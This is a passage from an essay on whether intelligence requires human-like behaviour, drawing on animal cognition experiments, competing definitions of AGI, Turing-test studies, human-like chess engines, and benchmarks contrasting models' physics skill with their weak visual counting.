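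In later work, Sloman compared designs with niches, by which he meant sets of requirements. Several designs may meet the same requirements, with different strengths and weaknesses. This is a good reason to doubt that shared limits would make all intelligent things alike. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan extends the idea to extraterrestrials, artificial minds, and creatures that could have evolved on Earth but never did.

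Describing a mind doesn't show that it could exist. People can imagine a cow-sized insect, though it probably couldn't breathe or hold itself up. Sloman's map shows which combinations of abilities to investigate, but we need other evidence to find out which of them could exist.

Dietrich and colleagues offer some evidence from human beings. They suspect that human intelligence, in all its varieties, may cover only a small part of the space of possible intelligences. People differ widely in memory, mental imagery and empathy, and someone who is very good at science may be very poor at social relations. If a person can be good at proofs but bad with people, there is less reason to expect the two skills to go together in every other species. This evidence is limited, though, because even an unsociable mathematician had a human upbringing and learned mathematics from other people.

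They don't separate intelligence from psychology completely. They report that researchers now widely accept motivation as an integral part of intelligence, which agrees with Dreyfus. They also want AI systems to be team players like us, able to recognise when they need help and whom to ask. This is mainly advice about what to build, but they also think teamwork is on the path to general intelligence. Even if motivation and teamwork both turn out to be necessary, that would not make intelligent things behave like people, since wolves have both.

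### An octopus and a box

Animals can show whether intelligence requires a human body and human needs, but not whether it requires a body and needs at all, since every animal has both. In *Fighting human hubris*, Hoffmann (2023) dates our last common ancestor with octopuses to about 600 million years ago. That ancestor may have resembled a small, flattened worm. Octopuses live mostly alone, usually die before the age of five, and have most of their nerve cells in their arms.

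Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, gave seven wild-caught octopuses an L-shaped box with a piece of shrimp inside. One leg was in a tight hole in a plastic partition, and the octopus had to bring the whole box through to its side. Octopuses usually grip an object and pull hard, but this box would come through only if they levered it around its corner. They first learned this with a transparent partition and the outer leg pointing up. The researchers then made the partition opaque, turned the box so that the leg pointed down, and finally pointed the leg in one of four directions at random.

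All seven octopuses passed every stage, succeeding in at least 80% of trials on the required days. Six passed the random stage on the first day, and none of the four directions was significantly harder than the others. Richter and his colleagues concluded that the octopuses had a general strategy and weren't just repeating a fixed series of movements.

A less generous explanation is that the octopuses learned to keep shifting and tugging until the box came loose, which would also work equally well in every direction. They were also slow to learn, and one took 24 days to master the first version with the partition. The researchers argued that differences in performance between stages counted against trial and error, but an animal learning by trial and error would also get worse just after a change. Boldness may matter as well. Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023), in *Octopus vulgaris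 Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*, found that octopuses readier to approach new objects were more likely to open a puzzle box, but didn't solve it any sooner.

On either explanation, the octopuses adapted something they had learned to a new arrangement, which people can do too. People also pull when they should push, for example at shop doors. But a person would probably study the box and turn it with one hand, while an octopus uses arms that partly control themselves.

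### A crow and two tools

Hoffmann puts our last common ancestor with birds at about 300 million years ago. New Caledonian crows use sticks as tools in the wild. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues tested whether 14 of these crows could plan ahead.

In one problem, the crow started with a short stick and could get meat only by dropping a stone onto a platform that collapsed. One compartment held a tube with a stone in it, which the crow could pull out with the stick. Another held a longer stick, which was useless for this problem. A wooden screen hid each part from the others, so the crow had to remember where the stone was and what it was for. Eleven of the 14 crows eventually made 16 correct choices out of 20, four of them after no more than five errors. A crow that guessed would get at least 16 out of 20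 right less than 1% of the time.

The researchers then gave eight crows a mixture of three problems. In one, the crow already had the stone it needed, so the correct response was to ignore both compartments. Four of the eight solved the mixture, though one needed extra trials.

The crows could have done this without much planning. They had already learned what sticks and stones do, and made about 31 errors on average in the harder part of their training. A crow might see the platform, think of stones, and remember that the stone was on the left. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, point out that various mental processes could lead a bird to use one tool after another. Gruber and colleagues don't know whether the crows represented the whole route or only the main decisions.

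But the crows can't have just reacted to the next thing they saw. In the second year of testing, a crow also failed the trial if it carried its tool to a compartment just to look, so it had to decide beforehand. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three of four crows chose different tools depending on which task they had seen someone prepare. Five other crows had failed the training. Remembering a hidden object and using it as a step towards something else is at least a simple form of an ability people rely on when they plan.

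The crows' mistakes were less familiar. Only four of the 14 solved the reverse problem, using a stone to get a stick. A person who could do one version would hardly notice the difference. Gruber and colleagues suggest that holding a stone may take more of a crow's attention, since these crows don't use stones in the wild. A crow called Saturn got the first problem right all 20 times but then failed the mixture.

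### A spider on a tower

Octopuses and spiders belong to the same branch of animals, which split from ours long ago, so we share the same last common ancestor with both. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, often by taking a detour that puts the prey out of sight.

*Arthropod Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which a *Portia* spider on a tower could see two raised paths, one leading to lures made from dead spiders and the other to dead leaves of about the same size. The tower and paths stood on a platform surrounded by water, which *Portia* avoids. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down and walk away from them before it could get onto the correct path.

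*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports what seems to be the same experiment, though it describes the second box as empty. Researchers tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. The great majority of the spiders chose the path to the prey, even though they could neither see nor smell it by the time they reached the paths. The result was statistically significant in every species.

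The spiders may not have planned the whole route. An earlier study of *Portia*, which the same review quotes, concluded that the spider plans "the initial stage of its detour" by scanning the scene. Perhaps it remembers only where the right path starts, and deals with each bend when it gets there. Natural selection may also have given these spiders a routine that works only for detours. Minsky made a similar point about flight. No bird has to discover how to fly, he argued, because the ability had already evolved over what he estimated at a trillion bird-years.

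*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* warns against treating the simplest explanation as the default. Jumping spiders have unusually large brain regions for learning and memory compared with other arachnids, and their prey behaves in many different ways. These facts give us some reason to expect complex abilities and to take planning seriously, but they don't show how much of the route the spider plans.

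If the spider *Portia* keeps a goal in mind after losing sight of it, it has an ability that we use whenever we go to another room to fetch something. Its behaviour is otherwise nothing like ours. It creeps across other spiders' webs, and sometimes lowers itself on a thread to seize the owner.

### What the animals have in common with us

If the generous explanations are right, these animals solve problems intelligently without behaving like people, so they are counterexamples to the claim that intelligence requires behaving like a person. If the leaner explanations are right, the animals may not be intelligent enough to count as counterexamples. But then they don't support the claim either, because a creature without intelligence can't show that intelligence requires humanlike behavior.

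The experiments give somewhat better support to the idea that intelligent things share certain abilities, such as remembering a goal and adapting the means of reaching it. A shared ability is stronger evidence of a general requirement when it evolved separately in each case. Tuna and dolphins evolved streamlining separately, so they are good evidence that moving through water favors that shape. But *Humans, fish, spiders and bees* argues that all these animals inherited working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a short time, from their last common ancestor. If so, people and spiders count as a single case, and finding working memory in both is little evidence that every intelligence needs it.

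Hoffmann quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who calls octopuses and their relatives "an independent experiment in the evolution of large brains". Octopuses and vertebrates could still have inherited a simple memory from a common ancestor and separately developed it into something more powerful. Octopus eyes evolved separately from ours but have the same general design, which is the sort of similarity Minsky expected. However, the parts of an octopus's brain don't match the parts of ours one to one, a difference Sloman would have expected.

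None of these animals can prove a theorem. A defender of the necessity claim could therefore restrict it to creatures capable of science and engineering. This is harder to test, because people are the only such animals on Earth. (*Xeno-Interpretability* reports the view that AI systems can surpass people in some respects while remaining different in others.)

The restricted claim is plausible up to a point. An octopus gets almost no help from its parents and dies young, so each generation has to learn from scratch. It is hard to see how such a species could build a spaceship. Perhaps engineering at that level requires long lives, teaching, or some other way of keeping what earlier generations learned. But a species could teach its young about metals without also teaching them human social habits, such as asking about one another's health.

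### What the visitor would need

If Minsky is right about arithmetic, the visitor from another planet uses the same whole numbers as we do, and human mathematicians can check its proofs about them. Its plan to return home probably has subgoals, such as finding titanium before repairing the hull. It can presumably also cooperate and communicate with its own kind, unless it built its ship alone.

None of this makes the visitor likely to enjoy music or stop arranging gravel. It needs a good memory for problems it has solved, but not for which of two people it met first. To show that the visitor is impossible, someone would have to explain why a creature can't do long proofs without something like our conversation and our typical mistakes. Neither Dreyfus nor Minsky explains this.

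Dreyfus's argument helps explain the visitor's odd greeting. The visitor has a body and wants to go home, so it can tell what matters when it mends a ship, but it lacks the concerns people use to judge what matters when someone says hello. A creature whose skin cracked at 40 degrees might expect a polite host to start by giving the temperature of every object in the room.

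## Human-level and human-like in definitions of general intelligence

Several of the largest AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and most definitions of it compare machines with people, though not all of the earliest ones did. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to two people who coined it independently. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could work almost anywhere that human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, of Legg and Hutter's formula, suggested it in 2001 for a book about systems that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones, a description that doesn't mention people.

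A definition that does mention people might require human-level performance, meaning results as good as people's; a human-like profile, meaning roughly our pattern of strengths and weaknesses; or human-like behaviour. The visitor from another planet gets human-level results in mathematics and engineering, but has neither a human-like profile nor human-like behaviour.

### Google DeepMind's definitions

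In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a technical paper on AGI safety and an announcement of it that defined AGI differently. The announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), described AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), set a higher standard, requiring a system to do as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

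Both definitions require human-level results or better, but nothing human-like. A system could satisfy them using methods that no person would think of, and "most" and "a wide range" allow surprising gaps in its abilities. But the definitions don't specify which tasks to count. If one list has chess as a single task and another has every opening as a separate task, a machine could be good at most tasks on one list and few on the other.

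Burnell and colleagues, who also wrote for Google DeepMind, come closer to providing a list. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculating what percentage of the sample the machine beats in each faculty. A machine that beat 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at attention would probably struggle with some things that most people can do.

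These tests measure what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues treat its usual problem-solving strategies, communication style and willingness to take risks as "propensities", which they would study separately. So most of what makes behaviour human-like doesn't affect the ten scores. Social cognition includes responding appropriately in social situations, but a system could do that without sharing people's habits, just as a diplomat can in a foreign country.

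The list of ten faculties comes from research on people. Burnell and colleagues think that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines probably have cognitive processes that people lack. A machine would get no credit for an ability unknown in people unless that ability helped with one of the ten faculties.

### A score built from human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed" a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper adapts its list of ten abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed that theory by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis to find which results correlate. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score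 of 100% means AGI.

Each ability counts for at most 10% of the score, so a machine that knows more mathematics than anyone alive can't use that to make up for a poor memory. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, partly because it scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to find out whether machines have the abilities people have, and not just ways to compensate for lacking them.

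The definition therefore requires human-level results on each of ten human abilities. This is close to requiring a human-like profile, but a machine may exceed people by any amount on any of the ten, so its profile could still be very different from a person's.

A few items concern behaviour. The machine's speech should sound "natural and not robotic", and it should converse without long delays or too many interruptions. It should be able to play or hum along to a beat. It also has to punctuate English correctly and know who is president of the United States. The visitor would lose marks on several of these. That is reasonable because Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure how close something has come to matching an educated adult, but not every lost mark shows a lack of intelligence.

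### Schneider's strict sense

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) says people commonly take AGI to mean a system that nobody could tell from a normal human by its performance on cognitive tasks. This notion, which she calls "strict AGI", requires human-like behaviour but not the same algorithms as a brain. The system must match people's results without doing much better than a person. A chatbot that writes ten pages in seconds already fails, because its speed shows that it isn't human.

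Schneider introduces strict AGI to criticise it. Designers would have to make existing chatbots worse at some things to meet the standard, and she sees no reason for them to remove an ability just to satisfy a definition. Turing's imagined machine, by contrast, had a reason to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because it was trying to win a game.

She uses "general intelligence" more broadly, for anything that combines information from different senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations. Dogs and octopuses qualify, and she thinks chatbots do too. She calls chatbots of the time "savant systems" because they combined abilities far beyond any person's with failings that are unusual in people, such as routinely making up answers. She worries that anyone waiting for strict AGI could overlook a machine that surpasses people but isn't like them.

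The definitions from Google DeepMind and Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrases "at least as capable" and "match or exceed", which both allow a machine to do better than people. They therefore don't describe strict AGI, though it may be a common assumption. A more widespread idea is that machines will pass through human level on the way to something higher. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "continuum of machine intelligence" that runs from human-level AGI to superintelligence and beyond. This idea doesn't require machines to behave like people at any point, but it does assume that we can place machines and people on the same scale.

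### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objections

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who build on Schneider's work, reject that scale. They object that "human-level" is a vague, shifting and arguably unprincipled standard. People tend to revise it when a machine meets it, as they did with chess.

The term "human-level" is vague because nobody knows how to add up different strengths and weaknesses. To do that, someone would have to divide cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, score the machine on all of them and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a model that gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56. Another model, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

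Even with an agreed list of equally important abilities, the ranking can depend on how we average the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) considers a family of averages. For n scores a₁ to aₙ, the average with exponent p is

A(p) = [(a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give the worst scores more weight. Suppose one machine scores 1.0 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth, while another scores 0.7 on all ten.

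- With p = 1, the uneven machine gets 0.91 and the steady one gets 0.70.
- With p = −1, the uneven machine gets 10/(9 + 10) = 0.53 and the steady one still gets 0.70.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* defends penalising gaps on the grounds that, in people, an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs their overall functioning. But this may not be true of machines, because how much a gap matters depends on what else the system can do. A person who can't form new memories will struggle to live alone, whereas a machine might keep written notes and search them in a fraction of a second.

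The human standard is arguably unprincipled because other animals, such as apes, presumably have general intelligence too. Apes do badly at human tasks such as spelling, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes shouldn't be the standard instead. We learn language easily and find abstract logic hard, so a test based on us is likely to give too much weight to what we do well. We also depend on very particular surroundings, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

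Some comparisons hold up despite these objections. A machine that is better than another at every task ranks higher however we weight the tasks. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical machine that beats 99% of people on each of their ten faculties. It would rank above someone average on all ten under any weighting, though a critic could still dispute the list of faculties. Weighting becomes a problem when a machine is strong in some areas and weak in others, for example if it is superb at proofs but can't make sense of a cluttered room.

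Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have a mixed profile of abilities, which they call strange intelligence, because its design, surroundings and goals are so unlike ours. They think machines will acquire a broad range of abilities without ever being humanlike overall. They add that if reasoning ability gives a thing moral standing, a machine might deserve moral concern even if its intelligence were nothing like ours. But, as they also warn, an unfamiliar intelligence might be unable to feel.

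### What an odd failure shows

Programs that label pictures can make mistakes that seem absurd to us. A program may mislabel a picture it used to get right because of a change too small for a person to notice. Some critics conclude that these programs never learned the concepts behind the labels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote one group of researchers who compared the programs to a Potemkin village, with impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

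Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue instead that a program that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot but may still be good at recognising objects. They draw partly on experiments by Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues, which suggested that such programs respond consistently to real features of pictures that people can't see. People have blind spots too. In a well-known optical illusion, two equal lines look different in length even after we have measured them. A creature immune to the illusion might find this ridiculous, but would be wrong to infer that we lack general intelligence.

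A bizarre failure doesn't by itself disprove general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to successes. A high IQ test score may go along with wider abilities in people, but we can't assume it does in a machine.

The words "on its own" matter because a single failure can change how we should interpret earlier successes. If a student has solved every equation in her textbook but is lost when the unknown is called y instead of x, her teacher will suspect that she memorised the answers. When a machine makes a strange mistake, we should likewise ask what the mistake implies about its successes, which is a separate question from whether a person would have made it.

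### Why people remain the benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues base their standard on people, whom they consider the only existing example of general intelligence. Schneider would add dogs and octopuses, but a defender of the human standard can reply that those cases are disputed, while hardly anyone denies that people qualify.

"General" also needs a reference class, or a range of cases to which it applies. A village's general store doesn't sell everything, but it is general because it stocks most of what the villagers need. No machine can do everything either, so a general intelligence has to be general relative to some range of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that generality is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Human tasks are a sensible choice because people buy and regulate AI. Chollet made a similar argument about tests.

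This is a good reason to use people as a benchmark, but not to require human-like behaviour. The engineer James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower because his customers knew what a horse could do. A twenty-horsepower engine does the work of about twenty horses without behaving like a horse. However, the comparison works so well because power is a single quantity that we can measure without horses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that general intelligence is anything like that.

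### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

Chen and colleagues announced in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI is here, a claim that depends heavily on how AGI is defined. They started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson, describing their argument for the University of California, reports that they don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superhuman abilities. No individual person is perfect or can do everything, and the human brain is only one way to build a mind.

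Chen and colleagues then considered increasingly demanding kinds of evidence. Adequate conversation is enough for what they call the Turing-test level. The expert level requires achievements such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They argued that the best language models had reached the expert level, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

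In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out a tension in this argument. Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body for general intelligence is an anthropocentric bias, because we would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it spoke to us by radio. But they define general intelligence by human tasks, and Story counts controlling a body among our core cognitive abilities. He argued that the alien might therefore be intelligent without having general intelligence as they define it. They could reply that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, or that the "almost all" in their definition allows for the exception. Both replies require them to decide which human abilities are essential, and the definition doesn't settle that.

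A stricter definition can lead to the opposite conclusion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the models tested by Hendrycks and his team did not match a well-educated adult, because that standard requires equal performance across the full range of abilities. Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, if one counted the human tasks a machine can do and the other looked for any important ability it lacked.

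*Nature* also published a reply that didn't depend on test results. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We get the concept of intelligence from human beings, and we have no other explanation for what they do. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. Showing otherwise would require evidence that the mechanism can't fully account for that behaviour.

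That standard is very hard to meet. If neuroscientists one day explain exactly how a brain produces a proof, the mathematician will still be intelligent. A mechanism can be reasoning even if we can fully explain it. Knowing how engineers trained a model also may not explain much about its particular abilities. In Johnson's article, Bergen, one of the four who claimed that AGI had arrived, says that we lack a detailed account of how those abilities emerged.

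Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, expand on another reply in *Nature*. They argue that success on tests doesn't establish flexibility in the real world, and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In one study they cite, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often agreed, but the models used different criteria and were confident where thin evidence made people hesitate.

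Overconfidence makes a judge less reliable, so it is a fault whether or not people share it. Using different criteria from people is a fault only if those criteria are worse. A doctor who diagnoses anaemia from a blood test isn't less competent than one who looks at the patient's complexion, even if most people would look at the complexion. So the study gives us a reason to distrust the models' confidence, but the models aren't less intelligent merely because they reached their verdicts differently.

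### How a human yardstick distorts comparison

To compare machines with people, we need an accurate idea of what people do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks we often use an idealised picture of human performance instead. He calls this "anthropofabulation", combining "anthropocentrism" with "confabulation", which means sincerely making up a false account of oneself.

One of Buckner's examples, in "Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?", is the complaint that neural networks need far more training examples than children do. He replies that we undercount the child's examples. A child playing with a single toy sees it from many angles and in changing light, and each view could count as a separate example. Counting this way narrows the gap in learning to recognise objects, but less so in learning language. Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, stresses how little language an infant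 hears compared with the billions of examples a language model needs.

In "Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation", Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is overlooking something that prevents a model from showing an ability it has. For example, researchers found that people were better than language models at sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave larger models a short prompt with examples, the models did better than the people had.

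Burnell and colleagues would guard against this by giving people and machines the same instructions and tools. That would have helped in Lampinen's case, but identical conditions can be unfair, as when a school gives a blind student and a sighted one the same printed exam.

The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, dismissing a method as not genuine because people don't use it. Neel Nanda and his colleagues studied a good test case, a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 is 3. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network instead treated each number as a rotation and combined the rotations using trigonometry. People don't add this way, but the method also works for sums that the network never saw in training.

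A network that adds by an unusual method is far too narrow to be generally intelligent, but its method is no reason to deny that it can add. Maudlin's view that intelligent things must work in ways "appropriately similar" to ours faces the same issue on a larger scale, because he would have to explain which differences in method matter and why.

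## What the performance of AI systems shows

The network that adds by combining rotations gives the same answers a person would, so it differs from people only in its internal workings. To find out whether ability and human-like behaviour can occur separately, researchers have to compare what machines do with what people do. If the two increase together, equally able systems should be about equally human-like, and much abler ones should be more so.

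### One model, two sets of instructions

Turing test experiments come close to keeping a machine's ability fixed while its human-likeness varies. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when Jones and Bergen gave it a character to play, but only 36% when they didn't. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports a similar drop for Meta's LLaMa-3.1, from 56% to 38%. Each model had the same training, and so the same stored knowledge, under both sets of instructions.

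Instructions can affect how well a model performs, but these instructions mostly told the model to conceal what it could do. Concealing an ability may make a model seem more ordinary, but it doesn't remove the ability.

The study's weaker players show the difference between intelligence and humanlike behavior even more clearly. Judges took ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program, for the human in 23% of its games. GPT-4o, which can translate, write software and explain a poem, won 21% when it wasn't given a character to play. Some judges who chose ELIZA explained that it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. They were comparing the players with their idea of a machine, and by 2025 people expected machines to be polite and well informed.

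Few judges tested the players' intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typing error. Judges were right most often when they said something bizarre or typed nonsense, though few tried this.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human-like but might be less able to work out how to do so. A newer model seems to have managed both. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and asked it to write its own instructions. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human player's. The games were in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for the model because Finnish is much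 rarer than English in training data. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges chose correctly in the end, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit, and 36 of 37 judges identified the machine. For comparison, they ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges answered correctly. They suspect that time limits helped the machines in earlier studies. But the length of a game didn't predict whether their own judges were right, and when Jones and Bergen extended their games to fifteen minutes, judges still chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. The choice of model and its instructions may matter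 more. Temtsin and colleagues told their model to write formally, in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes, which is an unusual style for a student in a chat.

Whether a machine passes for human also depends on the medium. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged recorded conversations. They identified real English conversations between people as human up to 87% of the time, while none of the speech systems tested reached 50%. A system can sound like a machine even if it reasons as well in speech as in writing.

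Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only various tests that resemble it. This makes it harder to infer a machine's intelligence from its pass rate, but the variation is still informative here because it shows that small changes in tone can turn a machine that judges usually recognise into one they usually mistake for a person.

### Moves that people would play

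In the imitation game, a machine can seem more human than a real person, so the result depends on what judges expect people to be like. Chess allows a more direct comparison because websites keep records of millions of games, and researchers can check whether a program would have made the same move as a particular player in a given position.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used games from the website Lichess. They divided players into nine levels by rating, a number that goes up when a player wins, and took 10,000 games from each level. They left out the opening moves, which players often know by heart, and rushed moves at the end. This left about 500,000 positions for each level.

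Researchers first tested two chess programs that play far better than any human. Stockfish examines possible continuations and scores the results using rules that experts helped to develop. Leela, an open version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself. No version of either program matched more than 46% of people's moves. The researchers then trained a network of Leela's type on human games to predict the move a person would play rather than the move that would win. This program, Maia, matched over 52% at its best. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that a player has over 30 legal moves on average, so random guessing would match about 3%.

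The difference is larger for weaker players. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Maia matches more than half the moves of people rated 1100, while Stockfish matches only about 35%. Later versions of Maia do better still. In tests reported in *Matilda* (2026), the larger version of Maia-3 matched 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61% of moves by those rated 2500 to 2800, compared with 49% and 52% for its predecessor, Maia-2.

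Weakened chess engines apparently don't make the same mistakes as people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish that looked different numbers of moves ahead. The strongest versions were the best at predicting the moves of people at almost every level, including much weaker players. Maia's preferences are closer to ours. *Modeling the Centaur* found that Maia favours captures and checks more than Leela does, which is a known human bias. But Maia doesn't seem to share the human tendency to overlook backward moves.

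Chess also gives some support to the idea that ability makes a system behave more like a person. Leela had no human games to copy, yet it chose the same moves as people far more often than chance. Many positions have only one sensible move, such as taking back a queen, and any competent player will find it. Minsky expected this kind of similarity between people and aliens, since both face the same problem. But the overlap is limited, since a program can outplay every human while choosing a different move from people about half the time.

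AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol is the best-known example of a move that people would not play. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play any given move. Its developers at DeepMind reported that it put the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo played the move anyway because its further training and calculation favoured it, and it won the game.

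Professional Go players have since studied such programs closely and adopted some of their ideas. If moves like move 37 become common, it will be human-like by the definition used here, which depends on what people typically do. It would be strange to conclude that the move had become more intelligent, because its merits depended on the position on the board in 2016, and players who came to appreciate it were learning something about Go.

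### Hard physics and easy pictures

Chess and Go programs do only one thing, so we need to look at language models to test whether a broad range of abilities can have a pattern unlike a human's.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A leading specialist could typically solve one in about a day or less, though someone from a neighbouring field would need much longer. In one example, the solver had to find a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, rework its equations for four dimensions, and write a program to solve them. One of the paper's own authors took about a day to do this.

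OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems without human hints, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers first marked several more answers wrong, but checking with the experts showed that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The problems covered so many specialties that the researchers doubted any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave the same model and 17 others much easier questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout.

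Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

A small error rate can produce a drop like this. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each answer right, and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). So the lower figure matters to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, but it isn't evidence of a large hidden weakness.

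The result also doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people. Four people tried the original question in each group, and their answers were right 91% of the time. That figure slightly overstates their accuracy, because the researchers had already dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. They didn't repeat the exam, but someone with a 91% chance of getting each answer right, and independent errors, would get 16 in a row right less than a quarter of the time.

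The models differ from people more clearly in which questions they get wrong. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or mistaking an arrow's direction. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 types of question by how well people and models did on them. The types that people found harder tended to be easier for the models. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, where −1 would mean that one was the exact reverse of the other. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. The comparison is rough, because people's scores came from a larger set of questions, including many that the researchers later discarded.

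More reasoning didn't remove this difference. When the researchers cut how much reasoning Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on pictures. A person who miscounts the mugs can usually correct the mistake by looking again.

The selection of questions exaggerates the contrast, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Questions chosen because people tend to fail them would make us look just as peculiar. However, *HumanSightBench* (2026) started with tasks people find easy, using 2,876 questions about pictures, and also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

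AI systems make some of the same mistakes as people. Many answers were off by one, often because one object partly hid another, which makes people miscount too. In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a well-known riddle and overlooked a changed detail. People make this kind of mistake too. Three of the four people asked about a historical event that never happened named a real treaty.

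A model that knows about black holes but can't count mugs reliably may still be intelligent, though a critic could disagree. Poor eyesight doesn't make a person less intelligent, and a blind physicist couldn't answer the question about the mugs at all. Stronger evidence against intelligence comes from cases where a model worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote down a different one. These cases are among the slips in simple text procedures, nearly all of which came from the smallest models.

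In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI systems asked to suggest new research problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. The systems also aren't good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is still worth solving. The researchers say the systems lack "taste", but admit that they couldn't measure it.

Taste in research problems is hard to classify as either an ability or a resemblance to people. It can mean recognising which questions will lead to a better theory, and any physicist, human or not, would be worse without it. It can also mean sharing current physicists' sense of what is interesting, which a system could lack and still be very good at discovering things. The two are hard to separate while human physicists are the only judges of which problems were worth solving.

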